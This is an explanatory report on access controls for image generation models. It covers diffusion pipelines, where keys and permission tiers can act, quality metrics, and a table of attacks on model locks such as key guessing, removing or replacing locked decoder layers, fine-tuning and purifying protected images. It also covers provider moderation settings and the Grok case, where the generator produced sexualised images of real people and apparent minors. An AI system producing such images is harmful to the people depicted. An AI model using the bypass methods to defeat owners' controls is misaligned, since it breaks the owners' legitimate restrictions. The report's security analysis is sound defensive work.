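# Access controls on image generation models: keys, passwords and permission tiers, and how well they resist attack

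## How an image generator works and where a permission can be enforced

A text-to-image generator is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Access control makes the result depend on who is asking. For example, a subscriber gets a sharp picture, a trial user gets a blurred preview, and a stranger gets a black square. Companies want this so they can attract customers with a free preview and charge for full quality. Artists may also want to publish their pictures online while controlling who can give them to a generator as references.

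A website can check a login before it runs the generator, which works as long as the generator stays on the company's own computers. Anyone who has a copy of the generator's files can bypass the login, so only a control built into the files can still restrict its use. Most designs for such controls date from 2025 and 2026, and for the most part only their designers have tested them. How the generator makes a picture determines which parts of the process a built-in control can act on.

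### One request, from prompt to picture

Most of this work concerns latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced them, and Stable Diffusion, a family of openly published models, made them common. Suppose a user types "a red fox in snow". A tokenizer splits the prompt into words and word pieces and gives each one a number. The text encoder then turns those numbers into embeddings, vectors that summarise what each piece means in its context.

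Next the generator draws its starting noise, an array of random numbers from the normal distribution. This array has the shape of a latent, the compressed form in which the model builds an image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the latent for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a grid of 64 by 64 positions, so the most computationally intensive work is done on a far smaller array than the picture.

A denoising network now turns the noise into a latent that stands for a fox. It can do so because of how its makers trained it. They took real pictures, buried them in known amounts of noise, and trained the network to predict the noise. The recipe for the burying comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*:

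x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here x_0 is the clean image (in a latent model, its latent), e is an array of Gaussian noise of the same size, t is the step number, and x_t is the mixture at that step. The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. If step s mixes in noise with variance β_s, then a_t is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t). Many papers write a_t as an alpha with a bar on top and use the plain alpha for the single-step factor, so the two are easy to confuse. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes √(a_t) as the fraction of the original signal left after t steps, with noise replacing the rest.

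Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. This schedule gives an a_t of about 0.52 at step 250, where signal and noise have nearly equal weight. At step 500, a_t is about 0.08, so the signal has a weight of 0.28 and the noise 0.96. By step 1,000, the signal's weight is below 0.01 and the mixture is practically all noise, which is why generation can begin from pure noise.

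In training, the network receives x_t, the step number and the text embeddings, and outputs an estimate of e. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error. Rearranging the formula and using the estimate of e gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e) / √(a_t). This estimate is poor near the noisy end, so the generator works in small steps. At each step, it removes a little of the predicted noise, adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise, and runs the network again. The last step adds no fresh noise. Later sampling methods need far fewer than 1,000 steps, often a few dozen.

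The prompt steers each of these rounds through cross-attention. The network computes a query vector Q from each position in the latent, and a key K and a value V from each text embedding (these keys are unrelated to secret keys). It then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the vectors. Each position receives a weighted mix of the text values, with the most weight on the words that match it best. Most generators also strengthen the prompt's influence by running the network with and without the prompt, then combining the two noise predictions as w times the first plus (1 − w) times the second. A guidance weight w above 1 pushes the picture further towards the prompt than the first prediction alone would.

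Finally, the image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. It is one of the two networks in an autoencoder; the other, the encoder, compresses pixels into latents. Rombach and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers can train the autoencoder once and reuse it with many different generators. This reuse weakens a lock placed in the decoder, because an unlocked decoder that reads the same latents may already be in circulation.

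Current models follow the same steps with different components. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) and *Mage-Flow* (2026) describe transformers trained by rectified flow, and Mage-Flow's text encoder is a general vision-language model. Rectified flow adds noise along a straight line, which *Paint-Anything* (2026) writes as z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t e, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the direction e − z_0 instead of the noise. A control that only replaces the decoder's output should carry over to such a model fairly easily, but one that depends on the older noise schedule or a particular text encoder would need redesigning.

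### Steering with a picture

A user can also show the generator what to draw. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, built a widely copied way of doing this for Stable Diffusion. An image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, turns the reference picture into one embedding. A small network expands that embedding into four vectors of the same size as the text vectors. Ye and colleagues found that simply appending these to the text vectors worked poorly, because the existing attention layers had learned to read text. They gave the picture its own cross-attention layers and added the two results together:

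output = Attention(Q, K, V) + Attention(Q, K′, V′)

The first term attends to the text and the second to the picture, with the same Q in both. The adapter has only about 22 million parameters, leaves the original model unchanged, and also works with other models fine-tuned from the same base. Anyone who holds an open model can therefore add the image route, so an artist gains little if the model's maker left it out.

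Newer editing models take in the reference picture differently. Paint-Anything compresses the source picture into a clean latent and places it beside the noisy one, so the denoising network sees it directly. The editing version of *Mage-Flow* sends the source through both the vision-language model and the autoencoder. A protected image is a published picture that its owner has altered slightly so that generators cannot use it properly. The alteration has to mislead whichever encoder the user's software contains, and one tuned against a CLIP-style encoder may not mislead an autoencoder. In the model that *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes, a request without a reference picture skips the autoencoder's encoder, but every request ends in the decoder.

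### Where a permission can act

Seven points along this path can carry a check.

| Point | What a control can do there | What the control relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Refuse the request or assign a permission tier | The model's files stay with the service |
| Prompt | Add code words that unlock a grade of output | Users cannot write those words themselves |
| Text encoder | Give wrong embeddings for a restricted subject unless the user has the key | Nobody swaps in an ordinary text encoder |
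| Starting noise | Require noise that only a key holder can draw | The denoising network fails on any other noise |
| Denoising network | Withhold or scramble some of the weights | Nobody can rebuild or retrain the missing part |
| Image decoder | Blur or blacken the finished picture | No other decoder fits the latents |
| Reference picture | Spoil the embedding that a generator takes from it | The alteration survives image processing |

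*Beyond Semantic Prompts* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier schemes by where they act along the same path. One hides chosen subjects at the conditioning stage, where the text enters, and restores them for holders of a secret key. Another makes good image quality depend on key-dependent starting noise, and a third puts key-controlled layers in the decoder. The paper's own design combines three of the points. The service looks up the account and writes the matching code words into the prompt, and a modified decoder produces an image of the grade those words specify.

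The position of a check in the generation process limits what it can distinguish. An early control can single out a subject because the words of the prompt are still separate. By the time the latent reaches the decoder, it already contains the subject, so a control there is better suited to limiting image quality. A late control also leaves a complete, undamaged latent in memory one step before the check, which is harmless on a company's server but much less so on a computer the company doesn't control.

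### Access control and its neighbours

Access control gives different people different results from the same request, and it acts before they receive the image. Three other techniques use many of the same methods for different purposes.

Watermarking hides a signal in the picture from which a detector can later recover information such as the account that ordered it. It does not prevent anyone from making or using a picture. Beyond Semantic Prompts combines watermarking with access control. The subscriber's sharp picture carries a hidden 48-bit message that identifies the subscriber, while the blur and the black square keep others out.

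Content filtering applies the same rule to every user. A filter might refuse or rewrite any prompt that names a living artist, without changing what the model can generate. Filtering differs from access control more in policy than in engineering, because a service that turns the same filter off for verified accounts is using it for access control.

Concept erasure goes further and changes the model itself so that it can no longer draw a certain person, object or style. Researchers who test erasure count any recovery of the concept as a failure, whereas a password scheme is meant to let the password holder recover it and fails only if somebody else does.

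The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods by the risk each one regulates. The three groups concern what protected material a model can absorb or give away, how it can express that material when it generates, and whether anybody can prove ownership or misuse later. The survey also divides each group into methods that protect data and methods that protect models. Model locking, which ties normal output to a secret, falls in the first group, on the model side. Prompt filters and erasure fall in the second group, on the data side, and watermarks fall in the third. This scheme fits access control as a whole only loosely. Alterations to published pictures appear in two places, depending on whether they obstruct training or editing, and graded tiers of output have no category of their own.

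Shi and colleagues find in their survey that proactive safeguards for models, which deny value to unauthorised users in advance, are much less developed than methods for proving ownership after the fact. Their table lists three examples of model locking, compared with twelve of model watermarking and fourteen of concept erasure. These are representative examples rather than a full count, but the imbalance is consistent with their assessment. They also list "capability-gated generation", which nearly describes the subject of this report, as work still to be done.

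### How researchers measure the result

Papers on access control report mostly the same five numbers, and all of them compare one thing with another.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two pictures pixel by pixel. For ordinary 8-bit images it is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values. It is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the pictures are closer. SSIM, structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows. Identical pictures score 1, and a score near 0 means the pictures share almost no structure. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a trained vision network responds to each picture, and it tracks human judgement better than comparing raw pixels does. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so 0 is a perfect match and higher is worse.

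FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of pictures. It runs both through a fixed recognition network, summarises the network's responses to each collection by a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and computes |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). Low values mean the collections look alike as a whole, but FID cannot grade a single image.

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is calculated as their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. When Shi and colleagues compared CLIP embeddings of captions with those of the pictures made from them, all seven watermarking methods in their test scored between 0.316 and 0.325. A score near 0.32 is therefore normal for a picture that suits its caption, while two similar pictures usually score far higher against each other.

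Their test of the three-grade decoder illustrates the other four measures. They decoded the same latents with the original decoder and the controlled one, and compared the results.

| Controlled output | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full quality | 45.1 | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Blurred preview | 21.3 | 0.597 | 0.685 | 174.9 |
| Black | 6.5 | 0.010 | 1.008 | 448.4 |

A PSNR of 45.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255, which no viewer would notice. At 21.3 the error is about 22 levels, and at 6.5 it is about 121.

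These figures are easy to interpret because each output has an obvious reference, the same latent decoded normally. But PSNR and SSIM measure only closeness to that reference, so a picture with a low score can still be useful. If the generator starts from different noise for the same prompt, it may produce another fox that is equally sharp and just as good for a user who wanted a fox, but the PSNR between the two pictures will be very low. Even the blurred preview at 21.3 decibels keeps the rough content of the scene, which may be enough for someone who only wants the composition.

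LPIPS and FID also depend on the choice of reference. When Shi and colleagues compared complete full-access pictures, watermark included, with the output of the unmodified generator, LPIPS rose to 0.32 and FID to 71.3, although their sample pictures keep the subject, layout and style of the originals. The watermark training had altered the denoising network, so the generator produced slightly different pictures, while the decoder changed almost nothing. The 71.3 is therefore not comparable with the 0.8 in the table, and it does not mean that paying customers get damaged images.

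None of the five numbers measures whether an outsider can defeat the control. For model locks, the survey by Shi and colleagues lists separate measures for this: how often attempts to use the model without the key succeed, how often an attacker recovers the key, and how often further training of the locked model restores acceptable output. The survey also reports that the field has no standard benchmark for such tests, and that this problem is worst on the model side. Each team therefore picks its own attacks, and a lock's reported strength depends heavily on what the team assumed the attacker had.

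## What the controls protect, and what an attacker may hold

Designers build access controls for image generation models with four separate aims, and a scheme that serves one aim well may do nothing for another. The people who get round these controls also differ in whom they harm and what they need to succeed. They include a subscriber who lends out a login, a company that keeps running a model after its licence ends, and a stranger who feeds someone's portrait to a generator.

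### Four aims

One aim of these controls is to protect the income a provider earns from paid tiers. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, Shi and colleagues consider attackers who are members of the public and have never registered, are on a trial or have let a subscription lapse. They want full-quality pictures without paying, and may try to repair the blurred preview with image software. Each picture is worth very little. Ideogram charges $0.03, $0.06 or $0.10 an image for three grades of output, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. At such prices, an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker can repeat it cheaply.

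A model's owner may also want to protect the money spent on training it. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers companies licences to the model's weights, which they can fine-tune and run on their own infrastructure. Here the attacker might be a licensee who keeps using the model without permission, or an employee who copies the files. *PCDiff* (Gai, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which puts a lock in Stable Diffusion's image decoder, assumes that the attacker has obtained the whole model through theft or unauthorised distribution. A single successful attack can be very expensive for the owner, because the attacker can publish an unlocked copy.

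A control can also protect the public from harmful or deceptive pictures, such as sexual images of real people or faked news photographs. Anyone who wants such a picture is an attacker, even a paying customer with a valid key. The person in the picture usually has no dealings with the provider.

Finally, people and artists may want control over their own images. *Adapter Shield* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this aim with three characters. Bob publishes his portraits or paintings. He gives Alice a password so that she can make new works from them with a generator, and he wants to stop Eva from doing the same. Eva does not need to break into a model because she can choose any generator, while Bob controls only the pixels he publishes.

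### What the attacker holds

At minimum, an attacker has an ordinary account, which lets them enter prompts and see the results. Almost anyone can get this level of access. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), OpenAI offers its newest image model on every ChatGPT plan and counts 4 billion images a week across its products. An attacker may also have a restricted output, such as a blurred preview, which they can try to restore. A protected image is a complete picture with a small alteration, and anyone who can view the page where the owner published it can save a copy.

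An attacker who also has the image encoder can compute a picture's embedding on their own computer and see how each change to the picture affects the embedding. Many generators use a public encoder. IP-Adapter, for example, uses a published CLIP encoder. An attacker is less likely to have the decryption tool that Alice uses, but would find it more useful. Jia and colleagues describe the scenario where Eva obtains this tool as more dangerous, because she can then try to guess the password.

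Someone with all the weights can run the model without supervision, inspect every intermediate result, delete parts and retrain the rest. A person with a valid key who is willing to share it ranks even higher, because whoever receives the key doesn't need to break the control. This order is only approximate, since a key that works only through a website, for instance, doesn't let its holder retrain anything.

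Six kinds of attack follow from these holdings.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Key guessing | Tries keys until one works, either at random or by following improvements in the output | Somewhere to test keys |
| Restoration | Repairs a degraded output with image software | A restricted output |
| Purification | Processes a protected image to remove the alteration | A protected image; the encoder helps |
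| Component replacement | Deletes the locked part of a model or swaps it for an unlocked part that does the same job | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the locked model further until it works without the key | The weights and some training pictures |
| Key leakage | Gets a valid key from somebody who has one | A careless or willing key holder |

Restoration and purification can use the same denoising or upscaling software, but restoration has to invent detail to replace what a blurred preview has lost. A protected image still contains all of its visible content, so purification only has to remove a faint addition without spoiling the rest.

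How hard a key is to guess depends on both its length and how the model responds to a near-miss key, a wrong key that matches the right one in most of its parts. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But if the picture gets slightly better with every correct bit, an attacker can flip one bit at a time, keep each change that helps, and find the key in about 128 attempts.

### When an attack succeeds

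Gai and colleagues define success with a quality score Q and a threshold, here called t. With the valid key, the model M should produce a picture that scores at least t. The attacker wins by supplying some other key K′ and still getting a good picture:

x = Generate(M, K′), with K′ ≠ K_valid and Q(x) ≥ t

Taken literally, the formula covers only pictures that come straight out of the locked model. It leaves out restoration, which happens afterwards, even though Gai and colleagues list post-processing among the attacker's capabilities. A broader version fits all the schemes better. Let H be everything the attacker holds and A the procedure the attacker runs on it. The attack succeeds if x = A(H) has Q(x) ≥ t and H includes no key that the owner issued to the attacker. This last condition allows the use of a leaked key to count as an attack, which the narrower formula rules out because a stolen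 key is still the valid key.

A threshold also says nothing about how many attempts the attacker gets. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, offer a definition that does. They study a different defence, removing a subject from a model's training data, but their definition carries over. They describe security as a game of the kind that cryptographers use, in which one round has four steps:

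1. The attacker adapts the model, giving M′ = T(M).
2. The attacker draws a prompt p and starting noise z from a chosen distribution.
3. The adapted model generates a picture, x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L examines the picture, and the attacker wins if L(x) matches the labels the attacker wanted.

An attacker with only an account usually can't change the model or choose the noise, which is drawn at random, so T does nothing. An attacker with the weights can adapt the model in any way and choose any noise.

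If each round succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one win in n independent rounds is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues write Q_α for the smallest n that raises this chance to α (this Q is a number of queries and has nothing to do with the quality score). They then require that

t₁ + t₂ · Q_α ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to generate and check one picture, and t_max is how long the defence should hold the attacker up. Their example for t_max is 20 years.

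Suppose a locked model produces a usable picture without the key on one attempt in twenty. An attacker then has a 95% chance of at least one success within 59 attempts, which take about ten minutes at ten seconds each. For the same attack to take 20 years, the success rate would have to be roughly one in 21 million. Both locks might ruin the average picture equally, so an average quality score could not be used to tell them apart.

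The inequality also leads to different requirements for different attackers. For a model that stays with the service, Creţu and colleagues want Q_α to be very large. For a model whose weights are public, they want t₁ to be close to t_max, so that adapting the model takes about as much effort as training a new one. They accept that nobody can show this for every possible attacker. A designer can only estimate r, t₁ and t₂ for particular attacks, and a good result applies only to those attacks.

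The largest difference between the two definitions is that the game has no key. A subscriber who makes a forbidden picture wins the game, but under the definition in *PCDiff* the same subscriber is using the model as intended. The game therefore suits controls meant to protect the public, but is a poor fit for those meant to protect income, which depend on who has paid. Pictures in the game are also labelled in the form the model generates them, so anyone using it to test a tier that gives blurred pictures would need to add a restoration step before the labelling.

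### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through manuals, former employees and captured equipment, and they take longer to replace than keys. By this principle, anyone judging a model's access control should assume that the attacker has read the paper describing the control.

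Gai and colleagues assume the attacker has the full weights and may know the mechanism in detail. They put the chance of guessing their 128-bit key at about one in 2¹²⁸, but that figure measures only how well the lock resists guessing. Unlike a message encrypted with a good cipher, which is useless without its key, a locked image model may still contain nearly everything it learned in training, and an attacker who can reach that by another route doesn't need the key.

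Gai and colleagues therefore add a second barrier. They insert extra layers into the decoder that have the same structure as the original ones, so that an attacker who wants to delete the additions can't easily tell which they are. With m extra middle blocks and n extra upsampling layers, they count the combinations an attacker would have to test as

C(m + 2, 2) + (n + 1)³

where C(m + 2, 2) is the number of ways to pick the two original middle blocks out of m + 2. They write that the cracking time grows exponentially, but this expression grows only with the square of m and the cube of n. For a configuration that they trained, with four extra middle blocks and one extra upsampling layer, it comes to 15 + 8 = 23. Even if the attacker had to get both parts right at once, there would be only 15 × 8 = 120 combinations, which a short program could work through in an afternoon at a minute each.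 Training leaves the original layers unchanged, so the right combination should give back the ordinary decoder.

This barrier depends on keeping a small detail of the design secret. It may slow down a casual thief, but by Kerckhoffs's standard it adds almost no security beyond the key.

### Whether locking a model prevents harm

Supporters of locks often move from "strangers cannot use this model properly" to "strangers cannot make harmful pictures". The step needs four premises:

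1. A harmful picture requires an ability that the lock withholds.
2. People without a key cannot get round the lock.
3. People with a key neither make harmful pictures nor pass the key on.
4. People without a key cannot get a comparable unlocked model.

If all four premises hold, the lock prevents the harm. Whether people can bypass the lock depends on the scheme, but the other premises can fail even if nobody can bypass it. A lock on image quality may withhold the wrong ability, since a blurred picture can still humiliate someone. Key holders are a weak point wherever a provider sells keys, because the provider can't tell from a payment what the customer intends.

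Anyone can check the premise about unlocked models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its files for download, often under a licence that limits their use. Arena (2026) is a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of pictures. In November 2026, it listed Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model in its art category. In Arena's overall table, the best open-weight entry, also from Alibaba, scored 1227, ahead of entries from Ideogram at 1199 and MiniMax at 1197. The leading closed model, from OpenAI, scored 1429. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 202 points means voters would prefer the open model's picture about 24% of the time.

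Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gives similar results and adds release dates. It lists Qwen-Image-2.1 at 1035 and the leader at 1195. OpenAI's flagship image model of April 2025 scores 1010, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, a closed model from September 2025, scores 1028. The best closed models of late 2025 score about 1100. The strongest open model is therefore roughly level with good commercial products of a year earlier, but below the best of them.

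These models are also easy to run. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* reports that Qwen-Image-2.1's image generator has 7 billion parameters, runs on older consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 3090, and accepts up to ten reference pictures. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) presents an even smaller open model, with 5.6 billion parameters and a base version for fine-tuning. The model ranks first among open models in the company's own tests.

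Closed models have pulled further ahead of open-weight ones. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), an earlier edition of the Arena ranking, scored the leading closed model at 1264 and an open-weight model from Tencent at 1152. The gap was 112 points, compared with 202 now. The comparison is loose because the site re-estimates its scores as votes come in, but one could argue from it that access controls on a leading model withhold more capability than they did a year ago.

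For most harms this argument is weak, because a harmful picture only has to clear the threshold t, for example by fooling people who glance at it on a phone, even if voters would prefer another model's picture. Once an open model can do that, the premise stays false however much closed models improve, unless viewers become harder to fool. The rankings measure general preference, not which deceptions each model can manage, so the premise may still hold for some demanding forgeries. The premise fails badly for the access controls that researchers have built on old models. Gai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Artificial Analysis rates at 548. By the same arithmetic as before, voters would choose Qwen-Image-2.1 over it about 94% of the time.

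The premise is most plausible for the models that least need a built-in lock. For example, The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature* reports that the company kept the highest-quality version of its Flux 2 family behind its own service and published the weights of another version. An account check can guard the version the company kept. A lock on released files can prevent public harm only while the model remains clearly better than what anyone can download.

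A lock may still reduce harm, even if it can't prevent it entirely. Many people who would type a cruel request into an app they already have would not install a generator to carry it out. The reduction could be large for a service that produces billions of pictures, but it depends on how much effort people are willing to make, which a test of the lock can't measure.

Unlocked rivals matter much less when the harm is lost income. A provider loses a sale when somebody takes its full-quality picture without paying, even if another company gives away something similar. Free rivals do limit what the provider can charge, but no lock could stop that competition. Ideogram sells its three grades even though anyone can download weights for the same model. It also requires a paid licence for commercial use, which a design agency has reason to respect, unlike somebody who is already making an illegal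 picture.

The threat to Bob comes from unlocked models. In November 2026, MiniMax released H3-Image, an open-weight model that can generate from reference pictures, and Eva can try it on Bob's portrait the same day. Bob altered the portrait before the model existed, and he can't change the copies that Eva and others have already saved.

### Hard cases

A login can be valid even when the person using it hasn't paid. If a subscriber gives her login to five friends, every request carries proper credentials and the model behaves as designed, but the provider loses up to five subscriptions. Shi and colleagues exclude shared accounts from their access-control attacks. Their watermark would identify the subscriber if one of the friends published a picture, but it couldn't show which friend had made it. A service can notice six people using one login and suspend the account. The owner of a locked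 model that runs offline can't monitor its use, and if all copies accept the same key, a single leaked key unlocks every copy.

An authorised user who misuses the model is a harder problem, because stronger cryptography doesn't help. When Alice enters the right password, the software recovers the original embedding of Bob's portrait, and she can combine it with any prompt. Bob may have given her the password to make a birthday card, but she can also use it to make an insulting cartoon. He can choose whom to trust with the password, but to restrict what they make, he would need a contract or a service that checks their prompts.

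What counts as a successful attack also depends on what the attacker will accept. Someone who wants a picture of a fox for a poster can give a blurred preview to an open model and ask for a sharp picture with the same layout. The result would have a low PSNR against the paid version, but the provider would still lose the sale. With portraits, a similar-looking stranger is no use to Eva if she wants Bob's face, but any unprotected photograph of Bob will do, including one that a friend posted years ago.

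## Permissions checked by the service

Most commercial image generators run only on the provider's servers. A customer sends a prompt over the internet, and the provider checks the account and the request before returning a picture. An attacker who has only an account can't inspect or alter the model itself. Security therefore depends on how well the provider knows its customers and how consistently it applies its rules.

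### One request, from login to delivery

Suppose a studio runs a greeting-card app that uses another company's image model. The app reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request carries an API key, a long password that identifies the studio's account. This key is unrelated to the key of a locked model, because the image model never receives it.

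The provider's server first checks the API key and looks up what the account may do, such as which models it may use. If the account lacks permission, the server refuses the request. In *Organization verification error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes being refused access to gpt-image-1, an earlier image model, because OpenAI's records did not show the user's organisation as verified. The user had already registered a payment method and submitted an Indian identity card.

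If the account passes, a filter examines the prompt and any reference pictures. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (2026) explains that a request blocked at this stage returns the status "Request Moderated". Otherwise the model generates the picture and the company checks it. If the picture fails, the customer receives the status "Content Moderated" and no picture. The company charges for neither kind of refusal, although in the second case it has already generated the picture. Checking the prompt first saves that computation, but the company still needs the later check because a harmless prompt can produce an unacceptable picture.

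The whole sequence amounts to a product of three checks, each worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a refusal:

delivered = A(u, m) · F_in(p, s) · F_out(x, s)

Here u is the account, m the model, p the prompt with any reference pictures, x the finished picture and s the strictness of the filters. If any term is 0, the service does not deliver the picture. Only A depends on the account, unless the provider lets some accounts use a lower s than others.

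A refusal that reveals too much can also help an attacker. OpenAI tells the developer whether the input or the output triggered the block and names a broad category such as violence, but it withholds the filter's internal labels and scores. It also advises developers to show their own users a generic message.

### Settings that developers choose and permissions that providers grant

Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* and OpenAI's *Image generation* describe settings that control what a request may produce. OpenAI may also require an organisation to prove its identity before it can use the company's image models, as described in *API Organization Verification*.

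| Provider and control | Values | Who decides | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, person generation | All ages, adults only, or nobody; if the developer sets nothing, the model decides | The developer | Whether pictures may contain people |
| Black Forest Labs, safety tolerance | 0 (strictest) to 5 (least strict); the default is 2 | The developer | How readily the filters block inputs and results |
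| OpenAI, moderation | "auto" (the default) or "low" | The developer | How strictly OpenAI filters, especially for age-inappropriate content |
| OpenAI, organisation verification | Verified or not | OpenAI, after the organisation applies | Whether the organisation may use models that require it |

Developers choose the person generation, safety tolerance and moderation settings in their requests. Black Forest Labs advises customers to try a higher tolerance if the filter blocks content that suits their purpose, and its instructions mention no application or identity check. The tolerance setting therefore depends more on the intended use than on who the developer is. OpenAI filters all prompts and images at either moderation setting, even when a developer asks for less filtering.

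The greeting-card studio can fix the strictest value for everyone who uses its app, and users can't change it if the studio's server sends the request. Another developer might let adults change the value. Either way, the provider sees only the developer's account and relies on the developer to know who is using the app. OpenAI's default setting aims to limit material unsuitable for some ages, but OpenAI may never deal directly with the child who opens the app.

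Google used to grant one of these permissions itself instead of leaving the choice to developers. Google's *FirebaseVertexAI Framework Reference* warned that generating people with Imagen, its previous family of image models, might need approval from Google's cloud support staff. A developer could write "adults only" into the request, but the value had no effect without that approval. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a discussion on a Google forum, a user reports that a prompt for a dog walking in a park worked, but one that added an adult man failed because the account was not on Google's list. An answer to Rival117 on another Google forum explains that the approval belonged to the cloud project, so everyone using an approved project presumably shared its permission.

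Providers also sell tiers of picture quality. OpenAI lets any customer choose between them, but charges $0.006 for a low-quality square picture from GPT Image 2 and $0.211 for a high-quality one, about 35 times as much. Earlier GPT Image models built a low-quality square picture from 272 image tokens, the units from which they assemble a picture, and a high-quality one from 4,160. When these models make a low-quality picture, the server never generates the extra detail, whereas a blurred preview hides the detail of a sharp picture that already exists.

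### Grok and the paying subscriber

In January 2026, xAI began requiring payment to generate images with its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Users could tag Grok's account in a post and ask for a picture, which then appeared publicly. Many had been asking it to undress people in photographs. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* summarises a study by the organisation AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to automated classification by Google's Gemini. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated and shared on X.

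According to NDTV Profit's *Musk’s X Probed By UK Over Grok’s Thousands Of Sexualised Images*, xAI limited image generation on X to paid users but left it free in the standalone Grok app. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer objected that the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The effect on xAI's API is less clear, though a payment rule would probably have changed little there because developers normally pay for API use.

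Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. X then announced measures to stop users turning pictures into explicit ones. The law firm CMS's commentary *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called this "a welcome development" on 15 January but kept the investigation open. Tabahriti reports in *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent* that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said the subjects had not consented.

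By October, the company, now called SpaceXAI, had also changed the standalone service. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that users in Britain can no longer view, generate or share pornographic content there. The limits depend on the user's location and the content, and CNA mentions no exception for subscribers. Ofcom is now deciding whether X met its legal duties. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it will issue a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision. The European Commission is also investigating X. Vergnolle described the outcome as still open on 3 December, in the week that an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

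Requiring payment can deter some abuse, but it doesn't show what a particular subscriber intends. A card payment gives investigators a lead, a subscriber loses money if the provider closes the account, and many people who would make an abusive picture on a whim won't pay to do it. Suppose, though, that a service has a million users, 1% of whom want to make abusive pictures. If 5% of the others subscribe but 20% of the would-be abusers do, because they want this particular feature, the service keeps 49,500 ordinary users and 2,000 abusers. The number of abusers falls by 80%, but their share of users rises from 1% to 3.9%. These rates are invented, but they show why a provider can't treat subscribers as more trustworthy merely because there are fewer of them.

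The published evidence doesn't give the real rates. AI Forensics took its sample before the restriction, so its figures don't show how much payment reduced abuse. The Reuters finding concerns the content rules. If the generator carries out an abusive request, a subscriber gets the same harmful picture a free user got before. On this evidence, payment is a poor indicator of trustworthiness. Requiring it may still reduce the number of harmful pictures if the provider does so on every access route and doesn't relax the content rules for subscribers.

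### Where account checks fail

A thief who steals an API key can do everything the account is allowed to do, including anything the owner had to verify their identity to unlock. Because the key is valid, the only signs of theft may be requests that come from an unusual place or arrive unusually fast. Until somebody notices, the thief can keep generating pictures, and at one every ten seconds that makes 8,640 a day.

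Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under a false name. OpenAI asks for an original government document, refuses scans and photocopies, and may require a selfie. A person may verify only one account or organisation. Under an earlier rule, reported by Singh in the newspaper *Business Standard*, the same document could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. The newer rule makes it harder to return after a ban, but a willing accomplice with a genuine passport can still pass. The check confirms who applied, but an applicant with a clean record may still misuse the model.

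An age rule can fail even when no user lies, if the service doesn't enforce it consistently. Ofcom found that, in certain circumstances, X let users who had never proved their age view pornographic material it had meant to reserve for adults. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that X has since changed its systems to block this material for everyone who is under 18 or unverified. This case concerns viewing, but a service that generates images needs the same rule wherever a user can enter a prompt.

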